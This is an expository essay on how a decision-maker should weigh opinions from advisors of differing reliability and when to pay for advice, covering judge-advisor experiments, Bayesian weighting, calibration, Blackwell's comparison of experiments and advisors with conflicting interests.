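# Advisors of unequal reliability and advice that costs: how to weigh expert opinions and when to pay for them

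## The decision-maker, the advisors and the price of advice

People often ask others for advice before making a decision. *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky) opens with the examples of an editor who sends a manuscript to two or three reviewers, a patient who sees a second doctor, and a shopper who asks a dozen people before an expensive purchase. In each case one person, the decision-maker, makes the final choice, and the others, the advisors, only report what they think. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines advice broadly, as any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision-maker about a specific problem.

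Advisors differ in reliability, meaning how closely their reports track the truth, and the decision-maker often has only a rough idea of who is better and by how much. Advice also takes money, time and effort. A consultant charges a fee, a reviewer takes weeks, and eight opinions that disagree are more work to sort out than two. Inside organizations, asking for advice can also be socially risky. Kämmer and colleagues list time, status and reputation among the costs that field researchers study, and they report that people ask for less advice when they fear that asking will make them look incompetent.

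Most people stop after a few opinions, and Yaniv and Milyavsky suggest two reasons. Getting more may take too much time, effort or money, or people may have learned from experience that a few opinions already contain most of what there is to learn. For example, an editor might stop at three reviewers because a fourth would be hard to find, or because a fourth would probably repeat the first three. In the second case, the difficulty of finding another reviewer hardly matters. We can't tell from the number of opinions alone which reason made someone stop.

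### Combining, learning and buying

The simplest question to state is how to combine opinions the decision-maker has already received, when he or she knows or assumes how good each advisor is. The second is how to find out which advisors are reliable, since they rarely come with a verified score. The third is which opinions to buy, which the decision-maker has to settle before hearing them.

Whether to buy an opinion depends on how the decision-maker would combine it with the other information available. To value the opinion, the decision-maker has to consider each answer the advisor might give, work out what to do after it, and compare the expected result with that of deciding straight away. The expected gain, before any fee, is the value of the advice. Even an excellent advisor's opinion does not improve the decision if no answer could change the choice.

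There is much more evidence on how people use advice than on how they seek it. Of the 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 68.5% dealt with using advice and 29.4% with seeking it (an article could count under both). In most of the laboratory studies, participants could not choose whether to receive advice.

### Origins

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, trace the mathematics of combining opinions to a theorem about voting that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each has the same chance of being right, somewhat better than a coin toss. A majority of such voters is right more often than any one of them. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and this figure approaches 100%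 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between the two premises, independence and competence. Later writers have also disputed the conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions rival results in which a limited, possibly small, group does best.

Condorcet assumed that voters were equally reliable and that their opinions were free. The theory of paying for evidence began separately, in weapons testing. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two designs of projectile by firing them in pairs. Standard statistical practice was to fix the number of rounds in advance, say at 1,000, and count each design's wins at the end. A Navy captain objected that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis,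 then government statisticians, could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, as Coleman and a co-author recount in a lecture on the episode. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) set out a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. This work grew into the field of sequential analysis. Someone deciding whether to consult one more advisor faces the same problem of when to stop gathering evidence.

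Psychologists came to the subject later. Brehmer and Hagafors (1986), in *Use of experts in complex decision making*, proposed an experimental set-up for studying staff work, in which a manager must combine several experts' reports. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the design that most laboratories still use.

### The judge-advisor system

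That design is the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the decision-maker. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, it was meant for studying the ordinary case in which several people speak and one decides. Research on groups had mostly studied members with equal say, while research on individual judgment had left other people out. The judge usually forms a first opinion alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer, and the advisor has no vote in it.

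*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes an experiment that follows the usual procedure. Thirty students estimated the years of 15 historical events from the last 300 years. They then answered the same questions again, this time seeing their own earlier estimate and one from an advisor, which the computer drew at random from 50 estimates by students in an earlier study. The advisor changed from question to question, so no advisor could build up a reputation, and the students never saw the correct answers. As an incentive, they earned a bonus of one shekel, about 30 US cents, for each final estimate with a smaller error than average.

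In Yaniv's sample question, about when the Suez Canal opened, the student estimates 1905 and the advisor 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student is 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early. The midpoint of their estimates, 1867.5, is off by a year and a half. So advice can help a great deal even when the advisor knows no more than the person asking, as long as they don't both err in the same direction.

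Because the experimenter records each person's first estimate, they can measure how far the advice moved that person. But this control makes the exchange between advisor and decision-maker rather limited. Kämmer and colleagues note that the two are normally anonymous, share no past or future, and finish within minutes. Treffenstädt adds that in many of these studies the advisor is just a series of numbers on a screen. Field researchers study managers who know their advisors and may take months to decide, but the researchers usually have to rely on what those managers remember about whom they asked. The laboratory is clearly the better setting for studying how people combine numbers.

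People may want advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they did not like to reject help outright. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than their own, as a person trying to be accurate would. But the experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which the researchers interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility. If so, some people who pay for an opinion that cannot change their decision are paying to share responsibility for it, and a theory that counts only accuracy will make them look more foolish than they are.

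### Weight of advice

The usual measure of how much advice a person takes is the weight of advice. It is the distance the person moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 1970, hears 1980 from an advisor, and settles on 1973. They have moved 3 of the 10 years toward the advisor's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if they had stayed at 1970, 0.5 if they had settled on 1975, and 1 if they had switched to 1980.

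The fraction doesn't always give a usable weight. If the advisor also says 1970, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, although the agreement may have made the person more confident. If the advisor says 1980, a final answer of 1985 gives a weight of 1.5 and a final answer of 1968 gives −0.2, neither of which makes sense as a share. Such answers are uncommon, and in Yaniv's experiment the final estimate fell between the first estimate and the advice more than 95% of the time. Advice very close to the first guess is a more common problem. When the two differ by a single year, moving that one year counts as adopting the advice completely.

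The mean weight in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27, so on average the students moved about a quarter of the way toward the advice. Treating the two estimates as equals would have meant a weight of 0.5, and psychologists call this habit of underrating other people's opinions egocentric discounting. The mean is a poor guide to the 450 individual answers, however. After rounding, the weight was 0.3 or lower in 58% of them, between 0.4 and 0.6 in 20%, and 0.7 or higher in 22%. For the overall mean to be 0.27, the low group must have averaged about 0.1 at most. So the students hardly moved in more than half of the answers, and in about a fifth they went most or all of the way to the advice.

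The formula measures how far an answer moves toward the advice, so it does not apply to yes-or-no questions. For these, researchers usually count how often the final decision matches the advice, a measure that Treffenstädt calls coarse unless each person makes many decisions. Another weakness is that a person who agreed with the advisor from the start counts as having followed the advice. Influence is also hard to measure when there are several advisors, because one final answer cannot show how much each of them contributed. Yaniv and Milyavsky, who gave their participants two, four or eight estimates per question, therefore tested which of several simple rules, such as averaging everything or dropping the estimates furthest from one's own, best predicted the final answers.

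### Bayes' rule in odds form

Weight of advice describes what people do. To say what they should do takes a standard, and for yes-or-no questions the standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and a probability of 50% is even odds, or 1. The rule is then one multiplication:

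odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

*Bayesian Updating* (2014), a set of MIT course notes, works through the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that often affects the eyes. About one person in 15,000 has the syndrome, so the odds that a given person has it are 1 to 14,999. Of the people with the syndrome, 70% have at least one of certain eye features, compared with 7% of everyone else, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.07, or 10. A doctor who sees such a feature should therefore multiply the odds by 10, which gives 10 to 14,999, or roughly one chance in 1,500. The diagnosis is still very unlikely despite the strong evidence, because the syndrome is so rare.

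An advisor's report is evidence that changes the odds. If an advisor is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, they say "yes" in 80% of the cases where yes is correct and in 20% of the cases where it is not, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 4. Someone who started at even odds ends at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Someone who started at 1 to 10 ends at 4 to 10, or about 29%, and should still bet on no.

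With a second advisor, the decision-maker multiplies the odds again, as long as the two advisors err independently. This means that, given the true answer, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an advisor with accuracy p gets the log-odds weight ln(p/(1−p)).

### One expert and three colleagues

A small example shows most of the difficulties. A decision-maker has to answer a yes-or-no question and initially considers both answers equally likely. A right decision pays 100 and a wrong one pays 0, in the same units as any fees, so a guess is worth 50 on average. One expert is right 90% of the time, and three colleagues are each right 70% of the time. Each of the four is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

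Suppose the expert says yes and all three colleagues say no. The decision-maker would choose no by majority vote but yes by deferring to the best advisor, and so needs a way to weigh one very good opinion against three fairly good ones. If the three colleagues all relied on the same memo, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, and it could count for no more than one.

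If nobody has spoken yet and every advisor charges, the decision-maker has to decide how much to pay the expert, whether one colleague's opinion is worth any fee once the expert has answered, and whether to buy all the opinions together or one at a time. The case also gives the figures of 90% and 70%, which real decision-makers seldom have. In practice, these figures have to be estimated from past answers, credentials or the way an advisor talks, and any of these estimates can be wrong.

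## What makes one advisor more reliable than another

The expert who is right 90% of the time and the colleagues who are right 70% of the time differ only in accuracy, but real advisors differ in other ways too. One advisor can be much more useful than another who is equally accurate, if the first makes errors that the listener can correct or makes only mistakes that do little harm.

### Noise and bias

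An advisor's errors may go in the same direction each time, which is called bias, or vary at random, which is called noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain the difference with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%, while one who has seen the first toss should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head.

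A biased forecaster sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. This forecaster says 0% or 60%, which averages 30% instead of the correct 25%. A noisy forecaster sees the toss of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. This forecaster says 0% or 50% equally often, just like the well-informed one, and is right on average, but the forecasts are unrelated to the outcome. Nobody could tell the noisy forecaster from the well-informed one without checking their forecasts against what happened.

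Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model of bias, noise and information to forecasts from four years of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They estimated that removing all the noise from the less skilled groups' forecasts would cut the score by about 50%, and removing all the bias would cut it by about 25%. Even training that the organizers designed to reduce bias worked mostly by reducing noise.

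These shares depend on the model, which counts overconfidence as noise. The researchers admit that the noise share could also include systematic errors the model fails to describe. Anyone who thinks of overconfidence as a bias would count part of that 50% as bias instead. The distinction still matters to a decision-maker because averaging several advisors' opinions reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise.

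A client can correct for an advisor's bias if they know its size and direction. For example, a client who knows that an appraiser always values houses 5% too high can adjust the estimate and lose nothing. This doesn't work if the client knows only that the appraiser is off by about 5% in one direction or the other, because they can't tell whether to adjust up or down.

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, turn this into a choice between advisors who are well informed and advisors whom the listener understands well. In their model, an opinion mixes the advisor's private information with a prior leaning. The listener knows how good the information is, but has only a rough idea of the leaning. Once the listener has allowed for the leaning as well as possible, the variance of the remaining error is

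1/π + 1/(π²v)

Here π is the precision of the advisor's information and v is the precision of the listener's knowledge of the leaning (precision is one divided by variance). The variance does not depend on the size of the leaning. Suppose a specialist has information of precision 2, but the listener knows the specialist's leaning only with precision 0.25. The variance is then 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. For a generalist with half the specialist's precision, whose leaning the listener knows with precision 10, the variance is 1 + 0.1, or 1.1, so the generalist is the better person to ask. Sethi and Yildiz mention that a pollster with a familiar slant can be more useful than one with a larger sample and an unknown slant.

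If an advisor is known to be wrong 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the listener should do the opposite of what the advisor recommends. A "yes" from this advisor multiplies the odds of yes by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, just as a "no" from a 90% accurate advisor would. The advisor's log-odds weight is about −2.2, compared with +2.2 for the accurate advisor. An advisor who is right half the time has a weight of zero, so their advice is useless.

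Reversing the advice of someone who is wrong 90% of the time works only if the listener knows the advisor's record. A listener who trusts the advisor instead will be wrong 90% of the time. The method also works only when there are two possible answers. If a detective who is usually wrong accuses one of five suspects, that person is probably innocent, but any of the other four could be guilty.

### Calibration and confidence

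Many advisors give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they say 70%, and likewise for every other number they use. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) of 0 and the second a score of 0.25.

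The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

To calculate the two scores, we put all the days with the same forecast into one bin. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each day's forecast and the share of rainy days in its bin. The refinement score measures how mixed the bins are, and is 0 if each bin contains only rainy days or only dry days. The forecaster who always says 50% has a single bin in which half the days are rainy, so their refinement score is 0.25.

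A third forecaster says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one. These forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so the refinement score is 0, but each is off by 25 percentage points, so the calibration score is 1/16. A listener with past records can correct this by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Foster and Hart prove that this can be done as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. In the long run, this removes the whole calibration part of the error, whatever the weather. It can't help with the forecaster who always says 50%, because separating that forecaster's rainy days from the dry ones requires knowing something about the weather.

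The sorting is the part of the expertise that the listener cannot supply. Calibration alone is poor evidence of expertise, because some procedures guarantee it in the long run without any knowledge of the weather. Calibration still matters to a listener who has no records and must use the advisor's probabilities as stated.

An advisor is more useful if they are more confident when they are right, because their confidence then helps sort the answers that are likely to be right from the rest. Suppose two advisors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. One always claims to be 80% sure. The other is 95% sure of half the answers and 65% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are calibrated and equally accurate, but the second has a Brier score of about 0.14 against the first's 0.16 (lower is better). Someone who needs to be 90% sure before acting could act on half of the second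 advisor's answers and none of the first's.

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the split into calibration and refinement holds for all of them. However, they also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking depends on the rule. Every decision problem produces its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from acting on the forecast. If two of these rules rank advisors differently, decision-makers facing different problems may be right to prefer different advisors.

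### Better for every decision

David Blackwell's result on statistical experiments also applies to people, and shows when one advisor is better than another whatever the decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition under which one source is more informative than another if any risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell's theorem says that this holds only if the second source can be produced by garbling the first, that is, by adding random noise to the first source's reports without looking at the truth.

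If you reverse a random quarter of the expert's answers, the result is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, the same as a colleague. Anyone who hears the expert can therefore produce advice as reliable as a colleague's, and can do at least as well as someone who hears only one colleague. This is true whatever is at stake and however likely each answer was beforehand.

*A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) ranks calibrated experts. The best is a perfect forecaster, who says only 0% or 100% and is always right. The worst repeats the listener's own prior probability. Between these extremes, the best experts are those whose forecasts the listener finds hardest to guess in advance, because a forecast the listener can already guess adds little information.

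The ordering compares advisors for someone who will consult only one of them, so a lower-ranked advisor can still add information to a higher-ranked one's advice. DeGroot gives an example of two calibrated experts who forecast only 25% or 75%, but whose forecasts are related in such a way that hearing both reveals the answer with certainty.

The more serious limitation is that many pairs of advisors cannot be ranked. Suppose someone must decide whether to treat something as a problem, and it is equally likely to be a real problem or harmless. Advisor A is right 80% of the time in either case. Advisor B never misses a real problem but raises a false alarm in half of the harmless cases. B's accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%, so A looks better.

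Now suppose a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Without advice, the decision-maker should treat every case as a problem, which costs 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If A says "harmless", there is still a 20% chance of a real problem. Ignoring the case would cost 2 on average and treating it only 0.8, so the decision-maker should treat it anyway. A's advice never changes the decision, so it is worth nothing. When B says "harmless", the case is certainly harmless and the decision-maker can safely do nothing. The only remaining cost is from B's false alarms, which occur in a quarter of all cases, so the average cost falls to 0.25.

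| | Misses, as a share of real problems | False alarms, as a share of harmless cases | Accuracy at even odds | Average cost if a miss costs 1 | Average cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advisor A | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Advisor B | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a miss and a false alarm each cause a loss of 1, A is the better advisor. The two advisors are equally good when a miss causes one and a half times the loss of a false alarm, and B is better when the ratio is higher. Once the ratio exceeds four, A's advice is worthless.

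Neither advisor is a garbled version of the other. B's "harmless" is never wrong, but A sometimes says "harmless" about a real problem, so no scrambling of A's answers could reproduce B's. To match A's rate of misses using B's answers, one would have to change 20% of B's alarms to "harmless" at random. Even with every "harmless" from B kept, this would identify only 60% of the harmless cases, while A identifies 80%. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with two possible states the comparison always depends only on these two kinds of error. Accuracy combines them into one number, so it leaves out how often each occurs, which is what someone most needs to know when one error is worse than the other.

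We can rank more pairs of advisors if we compare them on fewer kinds of decisions. *Lehmann's order*, which *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) discusses alongside Blackwell's, covers only decisions in which states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions suit higher states. It doesn't help rank A and B, because treating or ignoring a possible problem is a decision of that kind.

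### Advisors with interests of their own

So far the advisors have been honest. An advisor who cares what the listener decides may distort the report, and then the listener can't simply subtract a known bias. If a salesman knows that his customers take 10% off whatever he says, he can add another 10%.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what is now the standard model of advice from someone whose aims differ from the listener's. As *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes it, the advisor knows the truth exactly, the listener knows exactly how their aims differ, and the listener can't check what the advisor says. In equilibrium the advisor reveals only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. The closer their aims, the less information is lost. There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the advisor, who then has no reason to say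 anything meaningful. Valsecchi notes that the listener can learn more by, for example, consulting two experts whose aims differ from the listener's in opposite directions.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) examines whether a leader should consult a competent advisor with different aims or a less competent ally. The leader must choose a policy on a scale and wants it to match an unknown state between 0 and 1, about which she has one piece of evidence. The expert has another, equally good piece of evidence but wants a policy a fixed distance from the one she wants. The ally has aims closer to hers but poorer evidence.

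The main result is that the leader should prefer the expert as long as he tells the truth. He may do so even though his aims differ from hers. Suppose he wants the policy to be 0.11 higher than she does. If he is her only advisor, a lie would raise her policy by 0.25, which is 0.14 above the level he wants. The truth would leave it only 0.11 below that level, so he is better off being honest.

A second advisor can give the expert a reason to lie. If the other advisor's evidence is as good as the expert's, the leader relies less on each report, and the same lie raises the policy by only 0.2. The policy is then 0.09 above what the expert wants, close enough that he gains by lying. An ally with weaker evidence has a similar but smaller effect. So, if consultation costs little, the leader should ask both while the expert's aims are close to hers. As his aims move away from hers, she should first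 drop the ally to keep the expert honest, and replace the expert with the ally only when the expert would lie even as her sole advisor.

Migrow and colleagues point to Barack Obama, who kept George W. Bush's defense secretary, Robert Gates, despite their differences over Iraq. Such cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because other considerations could explain the same appointments.

In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) ran experiments on what happens when an advisor with a conflict of interest knows about a second advisor. Clients saw nine of the 900 dots in a grid and estimated how many of the 900 were filled. They earned a $5 voucher if they came within 10 of the right number, which was 301. The first advisor knew the number but was paid $5 if the client guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. The second advisor could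 study the whole grid and was paid only if the client was accurate. Clients knew how their advisors were paid.

First advisors who knew about the second overstated the number of dots by an average of 173, compared with 105 among the others. Clients still benefited overall from having two advisors, with 48% accurate, compared with 29% of those who had only the conflicted one. In a second experiment, first advisors exaggerated more even when the client only had the option of buying another opinion for $2.

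This looks like what the model predicts, but the reasons seem different. The advisors who knew of a second opinion said they cared more about their own payoff and less about helping the client. Sah and Loewenstein think the second opinion gave these advisors an excuse to be selfish.

Their third experiment fits less well with the model of Migrow and colleagues, in which a better-informed second advisor makes it harder to keep the first one honest. All the clients could buy a second opinion, which varied in quality and price. When the second advisor also knew the right number and cost only 50 cents, first advisors overstated by 70 dots, compared with 138 in the other conditions. Quality made first advisors more honest, probably because a client who hears the right number can see that the first advisor lied. The model's advisors care only about the policy and have no reputation to lose. Migrow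 and colleagues suspect that if advisors competed for reputation, a second advisor would encourage honesty.

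## Optimal weights when reliability is known

Suppose the advisors answer honestly and err independently, and the decision-maker knows how accurate each one is. For yes-or-no questions, Bayes' rule determines how much weight each answer should get. A similar calculation gives the weights for numerical estimates. When the advisors report probabilities, the right way to combine them also depends on how much of their evidence they share.

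### Yes-or-no answers

By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from an advisor of accuracy p multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1−p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. With several advisors, the logarithms add up:

log-odds of yes = ln(prior odds) + weights of the advisors who say yes − weights of the advisors who say no

where each advisor's weight is ln(p/(1−p)). The decision-maker should choose yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below. No other rule is right more often. For every possible pattern of answers, this rule picks the more probable option, so a rule that departs from it on any pattern picks the less probable option there.

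If both options are equally likely beforehand, the prior term is zero and the rule is a weighted vote. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives it for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states the same theorem and traces one proof to work by Shapley in 1979.

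The weight is 0.41 for an advisor who is right 60% of the time, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. In the running example, the expert is right 90% of the time and gets a weight of 2.20, while each colleague is right 70% of the time and gets 0.85. Two colleagues have a combined weight of 1.69, which is too little to overrule the expert, but three have 2.54, which is enough. If the expert says yes and all three colleagues say no, the odds of yes are 9 × (3/7)³, or about 0.71, so the decision-maker should choose no, although no is correct in only 59% of such cases.

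With all four advisors, the decision is right if the expert is right and at least one colleague agrees, which happens 0.9 × (1 − 0.3³) = 87.6% of the time. It is also right if the expert is wrong and all three colleagues are right, which happens 0.1 × 0.7³ = 3.4% of the time, for a total of 91%.

| Advisors heard | Accuracy with the best weights | Accuracy with a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 90% | 90% |
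| Expert and two colleagues | 90% | 86.8% |
| Expert and three colleagues | 91% | 84.7% (a coin toss breaks ties) |
| Three colleagues without the expert | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Under a simple majority, adding two colleagues makes the decision worse, because they wrongly overrule the expert 8.1% of the time and rightly overrule the expert only 4.9% of the time. With the best weights, adding them makes the decision neither better nor worse, but their opinions still affect how confident the decision-maker should be. The expert's answer is 98% likely to be right if both colleagues agree with it, but only 62% likely if both disagree. That difference could matter to someone who has a third option, such as waiting.

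An advisor's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence also depends on who else votes. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the best of them outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. This gives an accuracy of 70%, compared with 67.3% for a simple majority. If the weakest member improves to 65%, their weight rises to 0.62 and any two members outweigh the third. A simple majority is then the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%.

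Weak advisors can help even when much better ones are present. In another of Shapley and Grofman's groups, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either strong member alone. Under the best weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. This raises accuracy to 92.7%.

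Quite different weights can produce the same decisions. Giving the expert two votes and each of the three colleagues one leads to the same decisions as weights of 2.20 and 0.85, and so does a simple majority in which the expert breaks ties. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) calls this a balanced expert rule, because the expert loses only when everyone else disagrees. For five advisors, it lists only seven rules that weights can produce, ranging from following the best advisor to a simple majority. Slightly wrong weights therefore often leave every decision unchanged, although a small error can change some decisions when the weights are near the boundary between two rules.

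### What the theorem assumes

The simple weighted vote works only when the prior odds are even. Suppose the odds of yes are 1 to 10 before anyone speaks. The expert's "yes" raises them to 9 to 10, so the decision-maker should still choose no. If one colleague also says yes, the odds rise to 2.1 to 1 and the choice changes. At even prior odds, this colleague could never have changed the decision once the expert had advised. Uneven prior odds change the total needed for a yes but not the weights. Shapley and Grofman compare this to requiring a special majority for a constitutional amendment.

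Unequal stakes work the same way. If a wrong yes does ten times as much harm as a wrong no, the decision-maker should choose yes only when the odds that yes is correct exceed 10 to 1. The expert's "yes" alone gives odds of 9 to 1, so the decision-maker should choose no. If a colleague agrees with the expert, the odds rise to 21 to 1, which is enough to choose yes.

Berend and colleagues also explicitly assume that each advisor is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Advisor B doesn't fit this assumption, because B never misses a real problem but raises a false alarm in half of the harmless cases. B's overall accuracy of 75% would give a weight of 1.10, but an alarm from B only doubles the odds of a problem, so its weight should be 0.69. An answer of "harmless" from B is conclusive. The decision-maker therefore needs two weights for such an advisor, one for each answer.

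The theorem also covers only two options. An advisor who is right half the time is quite useful when there are five suspects, though worthless on a yes-or-no question. If the advisor's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four suspects, naming a suspect multiplies that suspect's odds against each of the others by 0.5/0.125, or 4. Shapley and Grofman point out that a group can break a larger choice into a series of yes-or-no choices, but how it does so affects how often it reaches the right answer.

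Two further premises fail most often in practice: that the advisors err independently, and that the decision-maker knows their accuracies. If the errors are not independent, agreement among advisors may be much weaker evidence than the sum of their weights suggests, or even evidence against the answer they agree on. Shapley and Grofman construct a case in which three voters who all agree are certain to be wrong. If the accuracies are unknown, they have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates carry over to the weights.

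### Numerical estimates

When advisors estimate a quantity, even a weak advisor can move the answer a little. Suppose two advisors make unbiased estimates, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the decision-maker gives the first a weight of w and the second 1−w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1−w)²σ₂²

There is no term for the two errors together because they are independent. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

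w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each advisor's weight is thus proportional to their precision, 1/σ². This is true for any number of advisors, and the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of their precisions.

For example, two appraisers value a house, with typical errors (standard deviations) of $5,000 and $10,000. In thousands of dollars, the variances are 25 and 100, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the better appraiser says $300,000 and the other says $320,000, the combined estimate is $304,000. Its variance is 0.64 × 25 + 0.04 × 100 = 20, so its typical error is $4,470.

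A simple average would have a typical error of $5,590, so ignoring the second appraiser would be better. Equal weights beat the better of two advisors only if the other's typical error is less than about 1.73 times as large. With the best weights, the second appraiser always helps, though not by much. Four appraisers with typical errors of $10,000 would supply only as much precision as one with a typical error of $5,000.

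The decision-maker's own first estimate can go into the average like any other. Someone whose typical error is twice the advisor's should move 80% of the way toward the advice. The students in Yaniv's experiment moved 27% of the way on average, as if the advisors' typical errors were about 1.6 times their own. This is very unlikely to have been true on average, since the advisors were other students.

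A decision-maker should subtract any known bias from an estimate before averaging, and count uncertainty about the bias as part of the estimate's variance. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, the specialist had a remaining variance of 1.5 and the generalist 1.1. If their errors are independent, the specialist should get a weight of only 0.42.

When errors follow a bell curve and the decision-maker has no other information, Bayes' rule gives this same weighted average. Other kinds of error can call for a different method. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of methods for combining opinions, retells an example by the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends of equal skill work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The average is $44, but that is right only if both made a mistake, and probably only one did. Christensen instead considers $43 and $45 equally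 likely. Averaging suits cases where every advisor is slightly off.

### Probabilities

Suppose one advisor says the probability of yes is 90% and another says 60%. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which gives 75%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 9 and 1.5, so the pooled odds are 3.67, or a probability of 79%. A third method treats each report as separate evidence and multiplies the odds, which gives 13.5, or 93%.

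| Method | Formula for two advisors | Result for 90% and 60% | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ | 75% | One advisor has judged the evidence correctly, and the decision-maker can't tell which |
| Logarithmic pooling | odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ | 79% | Both judge the same evidence, with random errors in their log-odds |
| Multiplying odds | odds = o₁ × o₂ / o₀ | 93% | Each has separate evidence, and both started from even odds |

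Here p₁ and p₂ are the reported probabilities, o₁ and o₂ are the same reports as odds, and o₀ is the advisors' shared prior odds. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and each is 0.5 in the example.

The most general approach is to apply Bayes' rule to the report itself. After hearing "60%", the decision-maker estimates how many times more likely this advisor would be to say 60% if the answer were yes than if it were no, and multiplies their own odds of yes by that ratio. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept this as correct for anyone who has the necessary probabilities, but consider it unrealistic to expect people to have them for every report any advisor might make. As a shortcut, they propose multiplying the decision-maker's odds by the advisor's odds, a rule they call "upco".

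The shortcut gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the advisor is calibrated and started from even odds. A calibrated advisor doesn't need a separate weight for reliability, because one who knows little will report something close to the starting probability. If the advisor is overconfident, the decision-maker should first correct the report. Suppose events that the first advisor calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time. The report then counts as odds of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the combined probability falls from 93% to 82%. The weighted vote for yes-or-no advice is a case of the same method, since a "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time counts as much as a calibrated report of 90%.

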